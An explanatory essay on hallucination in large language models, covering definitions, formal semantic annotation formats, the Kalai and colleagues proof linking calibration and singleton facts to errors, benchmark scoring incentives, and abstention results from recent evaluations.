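# Hallucination in language models, and whether formal semantic annotation reduces it

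## What hallucination, grounding and formal semantic annotation mean

A large language model generates text one small piece at a time, estimating at each step which piece is likely to come next. It learns to make these estimates from an enormous body of existing text. Such models write fluently on almost any subject, but some of what they write is false. Researchers call a false statement a hallucination when it is plausible and carries no sign of doubt. Some proposed remedies use formal semantics, which represents the meanings of sentences as structures with exact conditions for being true. These remedies keep an explicit record of who did what to whom, or of which facts hold about which things, in a form that a program can check. Whether such records reduce hallucination or make a system easier to interpret is still an open question.

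Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They asked three popular chatbots what PGGB stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, as the paper gives the answer as the Production Guild of Great Britain. None of them abstained by declining to answer or asking for more context.

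A hallucination is a plausible, confidently stated output that is false or that is not supported by the source it should rest on. The two parts of this definition have different histories. According to Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, the word entered the field through machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the original sentence. Summarization researchers then used it for statements in a summary that were not in the article. Once chatbots began answering questions without a source document, "hallucination" came to mean a false claim about the world.

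Researchers still use the term "hallucination" loosely. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, audited text-based papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences and found that only 35% define it as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only 4 had done so in their own work. A published "hallucination rate" may therefore count "I don't know" as a hallucination, which matters when a remedy being tested works by making a system abstain more often.

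### Faithfulness and factuality

Faithfulness means that an output agrees with the source or input the system received. Factuality means that it agrees with the world, regardless of the source, so an output can have either property without the other.

Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, show faithfulness failing alone. One of their models summarized a British news article about the Conservative candidate for mayor of London, and its summary placed the election in 2016. The article never mentions the year. The date was correct all the same, presumably because the model had picked it up in training. (The same summary also invented a politician, "Zac Goldwin", so as a whole it was no success.)

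A faithful answer can also be false. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an invented document in which the 2024 Summer Olympics took place on Mars. If a model is asked where the games took place according to the document, the answer "Mars" is faithful, and checking it against the document won't reveal that it is false. The answer "Paris" would be factual but unfaithful.

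The two failures usually occur together. Maynez and colleagues had three annotators judge each of 2,500 article-summary pairs, covering 500 articles with four machine summaries and one human summary each. More than 70% of the one-sentence summaries contained a hallucination. When a summary added information that a reader could not infer from the article, the addition was wrong over 90% of the time. These rates are out of date because the systems are from 2020, but the terminology is still used. An *intrinsic* hallucination misuses material in the source, and an *extrinsic* one adds material from elsewhere. Brunello (2026), in *Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, describes an intrinsic hallucination in which the source gives the height of the Eiffel Tower as 330 metres (1,083 ft), but the answer takes the figure for feet and gives the height as 1,083 metres.

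Bang and colleagues define hallucination more narrowly, as output that conflicts with the input or with the model's training data. By this definition, a model whose training data stops in September 2023 is out of date, but not hallucinating, when it gives Tokyo as the latest Summer Olympics. They prefer this definition because judging truth needs an outside authority, which may be hard to define or controversial, while training data and input are fixed. However, outsiders can seldom search a model's training data, and Bang and colleagues have to assume that it includes Wikipedia. On the broader definition, the Tokyo answer is a hallucination because it gives a reader who relies on it false information, stated with confidence.

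Liu and colleagues try to dissolve such disputes by making the standard explicit. An evaluator first fixes a reference world $W$ (a document, a database, the real world) and a policy $P$ for resolving conflicts between sources. A truth function then gives each claim $c$, made in response to input $x$, one of three values:

$$T_{W,P}(x,c) \in \{\text{true}, \text{false}, \text{unknown}\}$$

An output is a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false in the reference world. Suppose a passage places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street, and a model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no address. The reply is a hallucination if the reference world is the passage, but correct if it is the real world. The definition leaves that choice to whoever designs the test, which I think is right for a term that people apply to such different tasks.

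### Evidence and reference

"Grounding" has two senses that are easily confused. Evidential grounding ties each statement to a source, record or fact that supports it. Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) define a test for this in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*. A statement *s* passes if an ordinary hearer would affirm "According to *P*, *s*", where *P* is source material, such as a paragraph or part of a database, and *s* is interpreted relative to a stated time.

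In its simplest form, the test applies only to statements that can be understood on their own. "He was 25 years old" does not qualify because it doesn't identify the person. "George Harrison was 25 years old" does not qualify either, because it was true for only one year of his life. "George Harrison was 25 when his album *Wonderwall Music* came out" does qualify, and a paragraph giving his date of birth and the album's release date supports it, since his age can be calculated from the two dates. An evaluator can still test "he was 25 years old" when it is a reply in a conversation, by using the earlier questions and answers to write out the full statement and testing that. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately leave the quality of the source to a separate assessment, so the test measures whether a statement is faithful to its source, and a false statement can pass.

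Referential grounding is the connection between a symbol and the thing in the world it stands for, such as between the word "Paris" and the city. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) distinguishes it from four other uses of "grounding". One of these, epistemic grounding, links language to information in a knowledge base and is close to the evidential sense. The paper's example is MYCIN, an early medical program that searched a store of rules and facts to suggest diagnoses of blood infections.

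A system can have evidential grounding whether or not its symbols refer to anything. If every name in a database were replaced with an arbitrary code, so that an entry read "X17, R4, X9, source 52", a program could still confirm that an output matched the entry. Conversely, a Londoner who guesses at the mayor's name refers to a real person and a real office, but has no evidence for the guess. Philosophers dispute whether the symbols of either kind of system refer by themselves, but most experiments on hallucination measure evidential grounding.

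### How a language model learns and produces text

Developers first split text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers, and uses the vectors of the preceding tokens to estimate a probability for every possible next token. Training compares the estimate with the token that actually follows and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that govern its calculations, to make that token more probable in that context. Over a text with tokens $w_1, \dots, w_n$, the procedure lowers the quantity

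$$-\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1}).$$

The formula contains no term for truth, so a false sentence in the training text affects the weights in the same way as a true one. Kalai and colleagues derive a lower bound on errors after the first stage of training that holds even when the training text contains no mistakes. Later stages, many of which use human ratings of answers, discourage false output.

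To produce text, the program picks a token using the estimated probabilities, appends it and repeats the calculation. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, while sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities. In sampling, the program divides each token's raw score by a setting called temperature before converting the scores to probabilities, so a low temperature concentrates the choice on the most probable tokens. Another setting, top-p, restricts the draw to the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen total.

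A single wrong answer is therefore weak evidence about a model's parametric knowledge, which is what it can state from its weights without being given the facts. Kim and colleagues test each question in 30 paraphrases, with varying instructions and five decoding settings. If the model answers any version correctly, they call the original error a semantic illusion. The name refers to people who answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although they know it was Noah. If the model fails every version and never expresses uncertainty, they call the error a confabulation. Testing more paraphrases can turn an apparent confabulation into an illusion but never the reverse, so the count of confabulations is an upper bound on inaccessible knowledge.

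Kim and colleagues audited 91 papers and found that 15% concluded that a model needed outside knowledge. Most of those papers had never checked whether a different wording or decoding setting would be enough.

The whole method relies on the idea that one can infer a word's meaning from the contexts in which it occurs. The linguist Zellig Harris developed this idea, called the distributional hypothesis, in 1954, and J. R. Firth wrote in 1957 that you know a word "by the company it keeps". *What Large Language Models Know* (2024) illustrates it with a table of vectors calculated from co-occurrence statistics, which measure how often words appear near one another. The nearest neighbours of "queen" in that table include "princess", "lady", "Elizabeth" and "king". The essay describes language models as starting from ready-made tables of this sort. Current models generally learn their own vectors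 during training, but the same principle applies.

### One sentence in five formats

In formal semantics, to give the meaning of a sentence is to give its truth conditions, which describe how things would have to be for the sentence to be true. A person can understand these conditions without knowing whether the sentence is true.

Semantic annotation is an explicit, machine-readable record of what a text says. The formats differ in how much of the truth conditions they preserve, and a short sentence is enough to see it:

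*Boris Johnson is the mayor of London.*

The sentence was true from May 2008 to May 2016 and has been false since. The 2015 article in the example from Maynez and colleagues describes Johnson as the current mayor.

**Word statistics.** In "Boris Johnson is the mayor of London", a program that counts neighbours within two words on either side will pair "mayor" with "is", "the", "of" and "London", but not with "Johnson", which is three words away. A wider window would include "Johnson", but it would do the same in "Boris Johnson criticized the mayor of London". The counts provide evidence of how words are used without needing a human annotator, but they don't record who holds the office.

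A language model does much better than a table of pairs because it uses word order and a long stretch of preceding text. Training on the sentence "Boris Johnson is the mayor of London" makes "London" slightly more probable after "Boris Johnson is the mayor of", but it doesn't create a separate entry in the weights that a user could look up, date or correct.

**Abstract Meaning Representation.** AMR is a graph showing who does what to whom in a sentence. In its text notation the example looks like this:

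```
(h / have-org-role-91
   :ARG0 (p / person
      :name (n / name :op1 "Boris" :op2 "Johnson"))
   :ARG1 (c / city
      :name (n2 / name :op1 "London"))
   :ARG2 (m / mayor))
```

Each letter before a slash labels a node, and the word after the slash gives the node's concept. The top concept means holding a role in an organization. Its numbered arguments are the holder (`ARG0`), the organization or place (`ARG1`) and the title (`ARG2`). "London's mayor is Boris Johnson" should yield the same graph, because the format keeps the roles but not the wording. It also discards tense, so "Boris Johnson *was* the mayor of London" gets this graph too, and a reader can't tell from the graph whether he is still the mayor.

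**First-order logic.** A first-order formula applies predicates to named individuals and can generalize with "for all" ($\forall$) and "there is" ($\exists$). The core of the sentence is

$$\text{mayor}(\text{johnson}, \text{london}).$$

An interpretation assigns a man to "johnson", a city to "london" and a set of person-city pairs to "mayor". The formula is true exactly when the pair of Johnson and London belongs to that set. To capture the word "the", which implies a single mayor, one adds

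$$\forall x\,(\text{mayor}(x, \text{london}) \rightarrow x = \text{johnson}).$$

Logic also distinguishes readings that basic AMR does not. "Every city has a mayor" normally means that each city has its own, which is written $\forall c\,(\text{city}(c) \rightarrow \exists m\,\text{mayor}(m,c))$. Moving $\exists m$ to the front would change the meaning to one person being mayor of every city. The main gain is in inference, because a solver, a program that decides whether one formula follows from or contradicts others, can work with these expressions directly. The date is still missing unless somebody adds it as a further argument, and so is the source of the claim.

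**Triple.** A triple writes a fact as subject, relation and object:

```
(Boris Johnson, mayor of, London)
```

A knowledge graph is a database of such triples about named entities. It often comes with an ontology, which is a formal list of the types and relations allowed in a domain, with rules about them (such as that only a person can be a mayor). Triples are easy to store and search by the million, but a plain triple records only one relation between two things. It has no slot for "not", "every" or "probably". It also loses the uniqueness that "the" conveyed, unless a rule in the ontology restores it.

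**Triple with context.** A context annotation states when, where, by whom or under which definition a statement holds:

```
(Boris Johnson, mayor of, London)
   valid in: 2015
   source:   BBC article, 2015
```

The date changes the truth conditions, because the plain triple became false in May 2016 while the dated one remains true. The source mark is ambiguous. It may mean "Johnson was mayor, and here is the evidence", or only "the BBC described Johnson as mayor". If the BBC had been mistaken, only the second reading would be true. The two readings differ in the same way as factuality and faithfulness. Even this richest version omits the tone and emphasis of the original sentence, and someone has to fill in the extra fields correctly.

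### What a missing fact means

Suppose a database contains only that dated triple. Its answers to other questions depend on a convention. Under the closed-world assumption, whatever the database omits is false. Train timetables follow this convention, so if a timetable lists no train at 9:15, there is none. Under the open-world assumption, whatever the database omits is unknown, which suits an encyclopedia or a medical record that nobody believes is complete.

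| Question about 2015 | Closed world | Open world | In fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was Johnson mayor of London? | yes | yes | yes |
| Was Johnson a member of Parliament? | no | unknown | yes |
| Was Sadiq Khan mayor of London? | no | unknown | no |

The article describes Johnson as a member of Parliament, but nobody entered that fact, so the closed-world system returns a definite "no" in the second row. This is worrying because a reader could not tell the error from a hallucination. The open-world system avoids the error but gives a less useful answer in the third row. Additional rules can recover some of that usefulness. If they state that a city has at most one mayor at a time and that Johnson and Khan are different people, the open-world system can also derive "no" for Khan.

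The same convention affects how researchers score language models. In one worked example, Liu and colleagues treat a news article as a complete and authoritative description of events, which amounts to a closed-world assumption. Elsewhere they label a claim about the population of a fictional country "unknown", which their definition does not count as a hallucination. An evaluator who requires the source to support every statement would count it as one, so two laboratories could report different hallucination rates for identical outputs.

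Formal systems also make mistakes. An editor can enter Khan as mayor for 2015, and a solver will draw logically valid conclusions from the false entry. Errors can also occur in formalization, the translation of ordinary language into a logical formula or program. The article calls Khan the *likely* main rival of Goldsmith, so a converter that writes `(Sadiq Khan, main rival of, Zac Goldsmith)` has turned a forecast into a fact. Formal data can also be incomplete, as it was for Johnson's seat in Parliament.

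A fair comparison therefore uses the same questions to test a language model alone, a model with formal structure added and, where possible, a formal system alone. It must count errors made by the people or programs that build the record, as well as errors in the final answer. It must also report abstentions alongside wrong answers, because a system that replies "unknown" to every question never hallucinates.

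## Why training on next-word prediction produces unsupported statements

The training formula contains no term for truth, and Kalai and colleagues prove that even a model trained only on true text would produce false statements if it fit that text closely. For some kinds of fact, they estimate how many. They also argue that later training leaves many of these errors in place because most benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, give credit for a lucky guess but none for "I don't know".

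Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala proved an early version of the result in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2024), but it covered only facts that follow no pattern and left out prompts and abstention. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extended the result to errors in general, and *Nature* published the finished article in April 2026. Three of the four authors did the work at OpenAI.

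### Writing a valid text is harder than recognizing one

The proof compares writing text without errors to classifying texts as valid or invalid. Any language model can be used as a classifier, and one that classifies badly must also make mistakes when it writes. This comparison is useful because researchers have studied classification errors for decades and understand their causes well.

Let $X$ be a finite set of plausible texts, divided into valid texts $V$ and errors $E$. A text with a single false statement in it belongs to $E$. Real text follows a probability distribution $p$, and the proof assumes that it contains no errors, so $p(E) = 0$. The trained model is a second distribution, $\hat{p}$. Its error rate is the probability that a text it produces is an error:

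$$\text{err} = \hat{p}(E).$$

Half of the texts in the quiz come from $p$ and are valid. The other half come from $E$, with every error equally likely. A simple rule turns the model into a quiz-taker: accept a text if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of errors, and otherwise reject it. The misclassification rate $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ ("iiv" stands for "is it valid") is the share of the quiz that this rule gets wrong. The theorem is

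$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta.$$

Here $|V|$ is the number of valid texts, and $T$ is the set of texts that the rule accepts. The last term, $\delta = |\hat{p}(T) - p(T)|$, is the absolute difference between how often the model's output passes the rule and how often real text does.

Suppose the rule misclassifies 10% of the quiz, there are 364 errors for every valid text, and $\delta$ is 0.02. Then

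$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2 \times 0.10 - \frac{1}{364} - 0.02 \;\approx\; 0.18,$$

so at least about 18% of the texts that the model produces contain an error.

A smaller case shows where the terms come from. Let $X$ consist of 365 sentences, each giving a different birthday for the same person, and suppose the model has no information about which is correct. It gives each sentence a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so the rule rejects all of them. The rule misclassifies only the true sentence, but that sentence makes up half the quiz, so the misclassification rate is 0.5. No sentence passes the rule, so $\delta$ is zero. The bound is therefore 1 − 1/364, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365. Both are 99.73% to two decimal places.

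The general proof treats the rule's two possible mistakes separately. If the rule accepts an error, that error makes up only $1/(2|E|)$ of the quiz, but the model produces it with a probability above $1/|E|$. The error therefore adds at least twice as much to the model's error rate as to the rule's misclassification rate.

The rule can also reject valid texts. Suppose the valid texts it rejects make up 10% of real text, and so 5% of the quiz. If $\delta$ is small, about 10% of the model's output also falls below the threshold. Little of that output can be valid, because there are only $|V|$ valid texts and each one below the threshold has a probability of at most $1/|E|$. The rest must be errors, so the error rate is again about twice the misclassification rate.

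All this depends on $\delta$ being small. Kalai and colleagues expect it to be small after the first stage of training, because a model with a large $\delta$ could easily be adjusted to fit its training text better. If its output passed the rule more often than real text does, scaling down the probability of every accepted text by the same factor and scaling up the rest would improve the fit. Training tends to make such simple adjustments. A small $\delta$ is a weak form of calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if her stated probabilities match actual frequencies, so that it rains on about 70% of the days for which she forecasts a 70% chance of rain. Calibration doesn't require much knowledge, since a model that gave every text the same probability would have a $\delta$ of zero.

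Kalai and colleagues point out in the preprint that the proof covers any method that fits a probability distribution to text, not only methods that predict one word at a time. Replacing next-word prediction with another way of imitating the same text would leave the problem in place.

### Facts that appear only once

The bound has most force for facts that nobody could work out from other facts, such as birthdays. Kalai and colleagues model these as questions that each have one correct answer, chosen at random and independently of all the others. Each training example either gives the correct answer or abstains. A question is a singleton if the training data answers it exactly once, and the singleton rate $\text{sr}$ is the number of singletons divided by the number of training examples, $N$. With a probability of at least 99%,

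$$\text{err} \;\ge\; \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6 \ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta,$$

where $|E_c|$ is the number of wrong answers to question $c$, which is 364 for a birthday.

Kalai and colleagues say that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, the model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. The formula gives a smaller bound. For a singleton rate of 20% and a $\delta$ of zero, it is about 18% with 100 million training examples and about 8% with one million, so the 20% figure is a good approximation only for very large training sets.

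The model may remember every singleton correctly. The errors fall on birthdays that the training data omits, and we can use the singletons to estimate how common those are. This estimate goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose someone has been reading birthday notices, and one in five names a person who appears in no other notice. About one in five of the next notices should then name somebody new. A model can't have learned these people's birthdays, but if it imitates real notices it will still supply a date, which will be wrong 364 times out of 365.

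In their supplementary proofs, Kalai and colleagues show that a learner can come very close to the bound by memorizing every answer in the training data and guessing uniformly on new questions. Its error rate is at most about the singleton rate, and all of its errors are on questions it has never seen answered. No calibrated learner could do much better, because the answers to those questions are independent of its training, as if someone had chosen them at random afterward.

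The singleton rate is a share of mentions rather than people, so a few famous people can lower it. If ten notices name one celebrity eight times and two other people once each, the singleton rate is 2/10, although two of the three people are singletons. The error rate is also weighted by how often each question comes up, so a model could be wrong about most people's birthdays and still have a modest error rate, because most questions are about celebrities.

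The result also rules out simply adding many examples of "I don't know" to the training text as a solution. The learner in the proof abstains on a question only as often as the writers of the training text declined to answer it. That frequency does not indicate whether the model has seen the answer.

The bound holds for any algorithm that turns the $N$ examples into a calibrated distribution, including one that first converts them all into triples. Conversion alone does not add birthdays that are missing from the examples. A formal record could reduce the errors by supplying facts that the text lacked, as knowledge graphs are meant to do, or by letting the system detect that it has no entry and abstain.

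The arbitrary-facts model is a simplification, so real models may not behave as it predicts. Kalai and colleagues say that experiments published by Miao and Kearns in 2026 largely corroborate the predicted relationship between hallucination, the singleton rate and calibration.

### Why spelling and capital cities escape

Spelling follows patterns that recur throughout the training text. A model can learn to distinguish "Greetings" from "Greatings" with few mistakes, so its misclassification rate is low and the theorem allows a low error rate. Capital cities follow no such pattern, since the word "Australia" gives no clue that the capital is Canberra. But the training data mentions each capital many times, so the singleton rate and the resulting lower bound on the error rate are close to zero. This agrees with the observation that models rarely get capitals wrong. The same reasoning applies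 to Einstein's birthday, but not to the birthday of someone who appears only in a single obituary.

This explanation fits books and articles less well. Authors advertise their publications on web pages, CVs and reference lists, so few should be singletons, yet invented references have been one of the best-known kinds of hallucination. Rare facts are therefore only part of the explanation, which is consistent with the theorem because it sets only a lower bound on errors. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the model may be a poor way to store publication details, and remark that a neural network is less reliable than a database of publication titles filled from the same training data. This comparison gives some support for formal records from researchers who aren't trying to promote them, but they report no experiment on it.

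The model is also badly suited to counting letters. In the preprint, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 each time. Two other chatbots did no better, with answers as high as 7. The correct answer, 1, can be worked out from the prompt, but the model receives the word as tokens rather than letters.

Older models based on word statistics had a more severe version of this limitation. A trigram model predicts each word from only the two before it. Consider these two beginnings:

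- "She lost it and was completely out of ..."
- "He lost it and was completely out of ..."

The correct endings are "her mind" and "his mind", but the trigram model uses only the words "out of" to predict the next word, so it gives the same probabilities in both cases. If the two beginnings are equally common, it will be wrong at least half the time, however much text it was trained on. A model that uses the whole sentence avoids this error, but more context doesn't help a model predict a birthday that was never in the training data.

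### Whether hallucination is inevitable

The theorem makes some assumptions that favour the model. For instance, it assumes that the training text contains no errors, but real training text does, which should lead the model to make more errors. The version with prompts also assumes that the questions in the training data have the same distribution as the ones users ask. Kalai and colleagues admit this is unrealistic, and again expect more errors when the assumption doesn't hold.

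Other assumptions also limit where the result applies. Few facts are as arbitrary as a birthday. For example, a model can use a person's name to guess their native language much better than chance. The term $|V|/|E|$ can also be large enough to make the bound useless when a prompt has many valid answers, such as a request for a poem. It is also too large for a true-or-false question, which has one valid answer and one error. Kalai and colleagues prove a separate bound for multiple-choice questions without an option to abstain.

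Calibration is the assumption that matters most. It is reasonable after the first stage of training, but later stages change the model's probabilities, and Kalai and colleagues write that a finished model that doesn't hallucinate should be poorly calibrated in this sense. For example, if we add "I don't know" to the 365 birthday sentences and count it as valid, and real text always gives the date, then a model that always outputs "I don't know" makes no errors. Its $\delta$ is 1, because its entire output passes the rule and no real text does, so the lower bound falls below zero. The theorem therefore sets no minimum error rate for the chatbots people use, unless these have stayed calibrated.

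Other proofs also leave open the possibility of avoiding invalid output. Kalai and colleagues describe work by Kleinberg and Mullainathan in 2024 and by Kalavasis and colleagues in 2025 showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid texts or fail to produce some valid ones.

Such results have encouraged the claim that hallucination is inevitable. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the research for a general audience, rejects this claim because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. It accepts that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no available answer.

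The two positions are compatible. The proofs show that a model can't imitate the whole range of human text, or keep matching its frequencies, without making errors. OpenAI replies that a useful assistant doesn't have to do either. This reply is logically sound, and "must hallucinate" in the title of the 2024 paper applies only to calibrated models. But a model that always abstains is useless, so the reply has practical value only if a system can detect which of its answers are guesses.

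There is some evidence that a language model's uncertainty can be detected. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, the first in March or July (the format was ambiguous), the second in June and the third in January. All were wrong, as his birthday is in the autumn. The model did not follow the instruction, but comparing its answers showed that it was guessing. Their preprint also cites 2022 work by Kadavath and colleagues, which found that a model's internal activity and its answers about its own knowledge both help to predict whether it is right.

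### Why later training leaves guessing in place

Several of the methods that developers use after the first stage of training reduce hallucination, including the repetition of conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. But these methods can also increase it. According to the preprint, Gekhman and colleagues found in 2024 that training a model on new information first lowered its hallucination rate and later raised it.

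Kalai and colleagues attribute the persistence of hallucination to benchmark scoring. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for anything else. Under this rule, a random guess at someone's birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average, while "I don't know" earns zero. Any guess with some chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining. Developers use these scores to choose training data, methods and which model to release, so the scoring rule can encourage guessing even if no one trains the model directly on the benchmark.

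They examined ten evaluations from four influential leaderboards to find out how common this scoring is. Only WildBench gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and it gave little. On its ten-point scale, a response that does not help the user scores 3 or 4, while a fair response with problems such as hallucinations scores 5 or 6, so an invented answer can score higher than "I don't know".

Two of OpenAI's own models show how much accuracy can hide. SimpleQA is a set of 4,326 short factual questions. On these, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini gave the following results when nobody told them how wrong answers would count:

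| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

o4-mini had higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini because it guessed more often, but it also gave more than three times as many wrong answers. When the researchers told both models that only correct answers would earn credit, GPT-5-mini guessed more too, and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, against 20.2% for o4-mini.

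Kalai and colleagues argue convincingly that scoring creates an incentive to guess, but they did not train one model under each scoring rule and compare the results, so how much hallucination the incentive causes is unknown. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it abstained on most of these questions and scored lower as a result, which is evidence that the incentive isn't overwhelming.

### An experiment with stated penalties

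The proposed remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers and to tell the model how many. Suppose that a correct answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer $-L$. A model that is right with probability $q$ can expect $q - (1-q)L$ from answering, which is above zero only if

$$q > \frac{L}{1+L}.$$

If a correct answer earns 1 point and not answering earns 0, a 1-point penalty for a wrong answer makes it worth answering only when the chance of being right is above 50%. Penalties of 3 and 9 points raise this threshold to 75% and 90%. Teachers have long used such penalties in exams. Kalai and colleagues add that the question should state the scoring, which they call an open rubric.

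They tested the idea in February 2026 on all the SimpleQA questions, using Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The purpose was to find out which scoring rules would encourage a developer to adopt a simple method of reducing hallucination, not to rank the models. In this method, the model answers the same question twice and then judges whether its two answers agree. If they do, the system gives the first answer. Otherwise, it abstains.

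Each cell in the table below gives the result without the method, then with it. For the first two columns, the prompt did not mention scoring. For the last column, the prompt stated scoring equivalent to a penalty of 1 per wrong answer. The share of wrong answers is accuracy minus the score with that penalty.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Score with stated penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 0.46 → 0.55 |
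| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The method cut wrong answers by a third to two-thirds, but it lowered accuracy for all four models because some of the answers it withheld were correct. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it, but it raised every score when wrong answers carried the stated penalty.

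When the prompt said that errors would not be penalized, abstaining made no sense, so the model chose the better of its two answers instead. This also raised every score slightly.

Stating the penalty in the prompt raised scores even without the method. With a penalty of 1 that the prompt didn't mention, GPT-5 scored 0.05 and Grok 4 scored 0.02. When the prompt stated the penalty, they scored 0.18 and 0.22, so the models can evidently adjust how often they guess.

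The models did not adjust enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the method, so each would have done better by abstaining on every question. This is evidence against the view that models guess only because tests reward it, since they still guessed too much when the instructions penalized wrong answers. A defender of that view could reply that the models learned to guess under the old scoring, and that a line in a prompt can't undo this. The experiment doesn't show whether that reply is right, because none of the models had been trained with stated penalties.

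The agreement check also accepts a false answer if the model gives it twice, which is presumably why between 9% and 20% of the answers were still wrong. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that, outside a test, few users state how serious an error would be. A model would therefore have to judge from the context that a wrong elevator capacity is worse than a wrong acronym.

### Hallucination and abstention rates in autumn 2026

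The strongest current models differ greatly in how often they abstain. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a test of factual recall from a company that evaluates AI models, reports three measures:

- **Accuracy** is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly.
- **Net score** rewards correct answers, penalizes wrong ones and does not penalize abstention. It runs from −100 to 100, with zero for a model that is wrong as often as it is right.
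- **Hallucination rate** is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that are not correct, which also include partial answers and abstentions.

A hallucination rate of 50% means that when the model failed to give a correct answer, it gave a wrong one half the time. It doesn't mean that half of the answers are false.

A different model leads on each measure. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score (54), followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (48) and Claude Fable 5.1 (46). Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy (68%). Gemini 4 Argon, another Google model, has the lowest hallucination rate (4%), followed by Carbon (11%).

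The published figures make it possible to work out roughly what two of these models did with the questions, taking the net score as the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained or partial | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% |

Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly, but it also gives over four times as many wrong answers. Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Argon is even more cautious. Its net score is not among the top three, so its accuracy can't be much above 48%, and it must decline or only partly answer about half of the questions.

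A low hallucination rate does not show that a model knows much. On the previous version of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* test, the lowest rate in September 2026 was 1%, achieved by MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. By the definition of the rate, it must have abstained or answered partially on 99% of the questions it did not get right. The best net score at that time was 44, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, followed by Fable 5.1 with 43.

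That version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. A language model wrote the questions from academic and industry sources. The October revision removed questions that had become too easy, so scores from the two versions aren't directly comparable. Neither version measures how often a model is wrong in everyday use, where many questions are easier, or how faithfully it summarizes a document.

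Even so, the best net score rose substantially within a year. When Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced the test in November 2025, the lowest hallucination rate was 28%, for Claude 4.5 Haiku. Only three models had a net score above zero, and the highest was 4.8. By spring 2026, Artificial Analysis listed a best score of 33, for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.

Google's models have changed particularly sharply. Google DeepMind (2025) cited a rise in accuracy from 54.5% to 72.1% on SimpleQA Verified, a test of short factual answers, as evidence that Gemini had become more factual. But accuracy alone can't show whether wrong answers had become rarer. TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* reported that Gemini 3 Flash had a hallucination rate of 91% on AA-Omniscience, so it almost always gave a wrong answer when it lacked the right one. The Gemini 4 models' rates of 4% and 11% suggest that developers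 can train a strong model to abstain.

Scoring may have contributed to this. By September 2026, Artificial Analysis had made AA-Omniscience one of the ten tests in its general ranking of models, so a widely followed leaderboard had begun to penalize wrong answers, much as Kalai and colleagues recommend. It is not known whether Google was responding to that ranking.

Anthropic reports that its model Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions that it must answer from memory. The newer model gives more correct answers but also more incorrect ones. Its net score is slightly lower, although a test that counted only correct answers would rank it higher.

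## How learned word associations override the context inside a model

A model that has never seen someone's birthday can only guess it, but models also make mistakes when the prompt contains all the information they need. In *Distributional Semantics Tracing*, Bhatia, Sripada and colleagues (2025) told a language model that the speaker was in a forest and saw a trunk, then asked whether the trunk was an automobile part. The model wrongly answered "Yes."

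In American English, the luggage compartment of a car is also called a trunk. The word "forest" makes it clear that the speaker means a tree trunk, and the model presumably had no gap in its knowledge of trees. Bhatia and colleagues propose that the model learned a strong association between "trunk" and cars from its training text, and that this association shifts its internal state toward cars as it processes the prompt. They call this "correlation-driven representational drift" and try to show it happening with their method, Distributional Semantics Tracing (DST).

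### Following "trunk" through the layers

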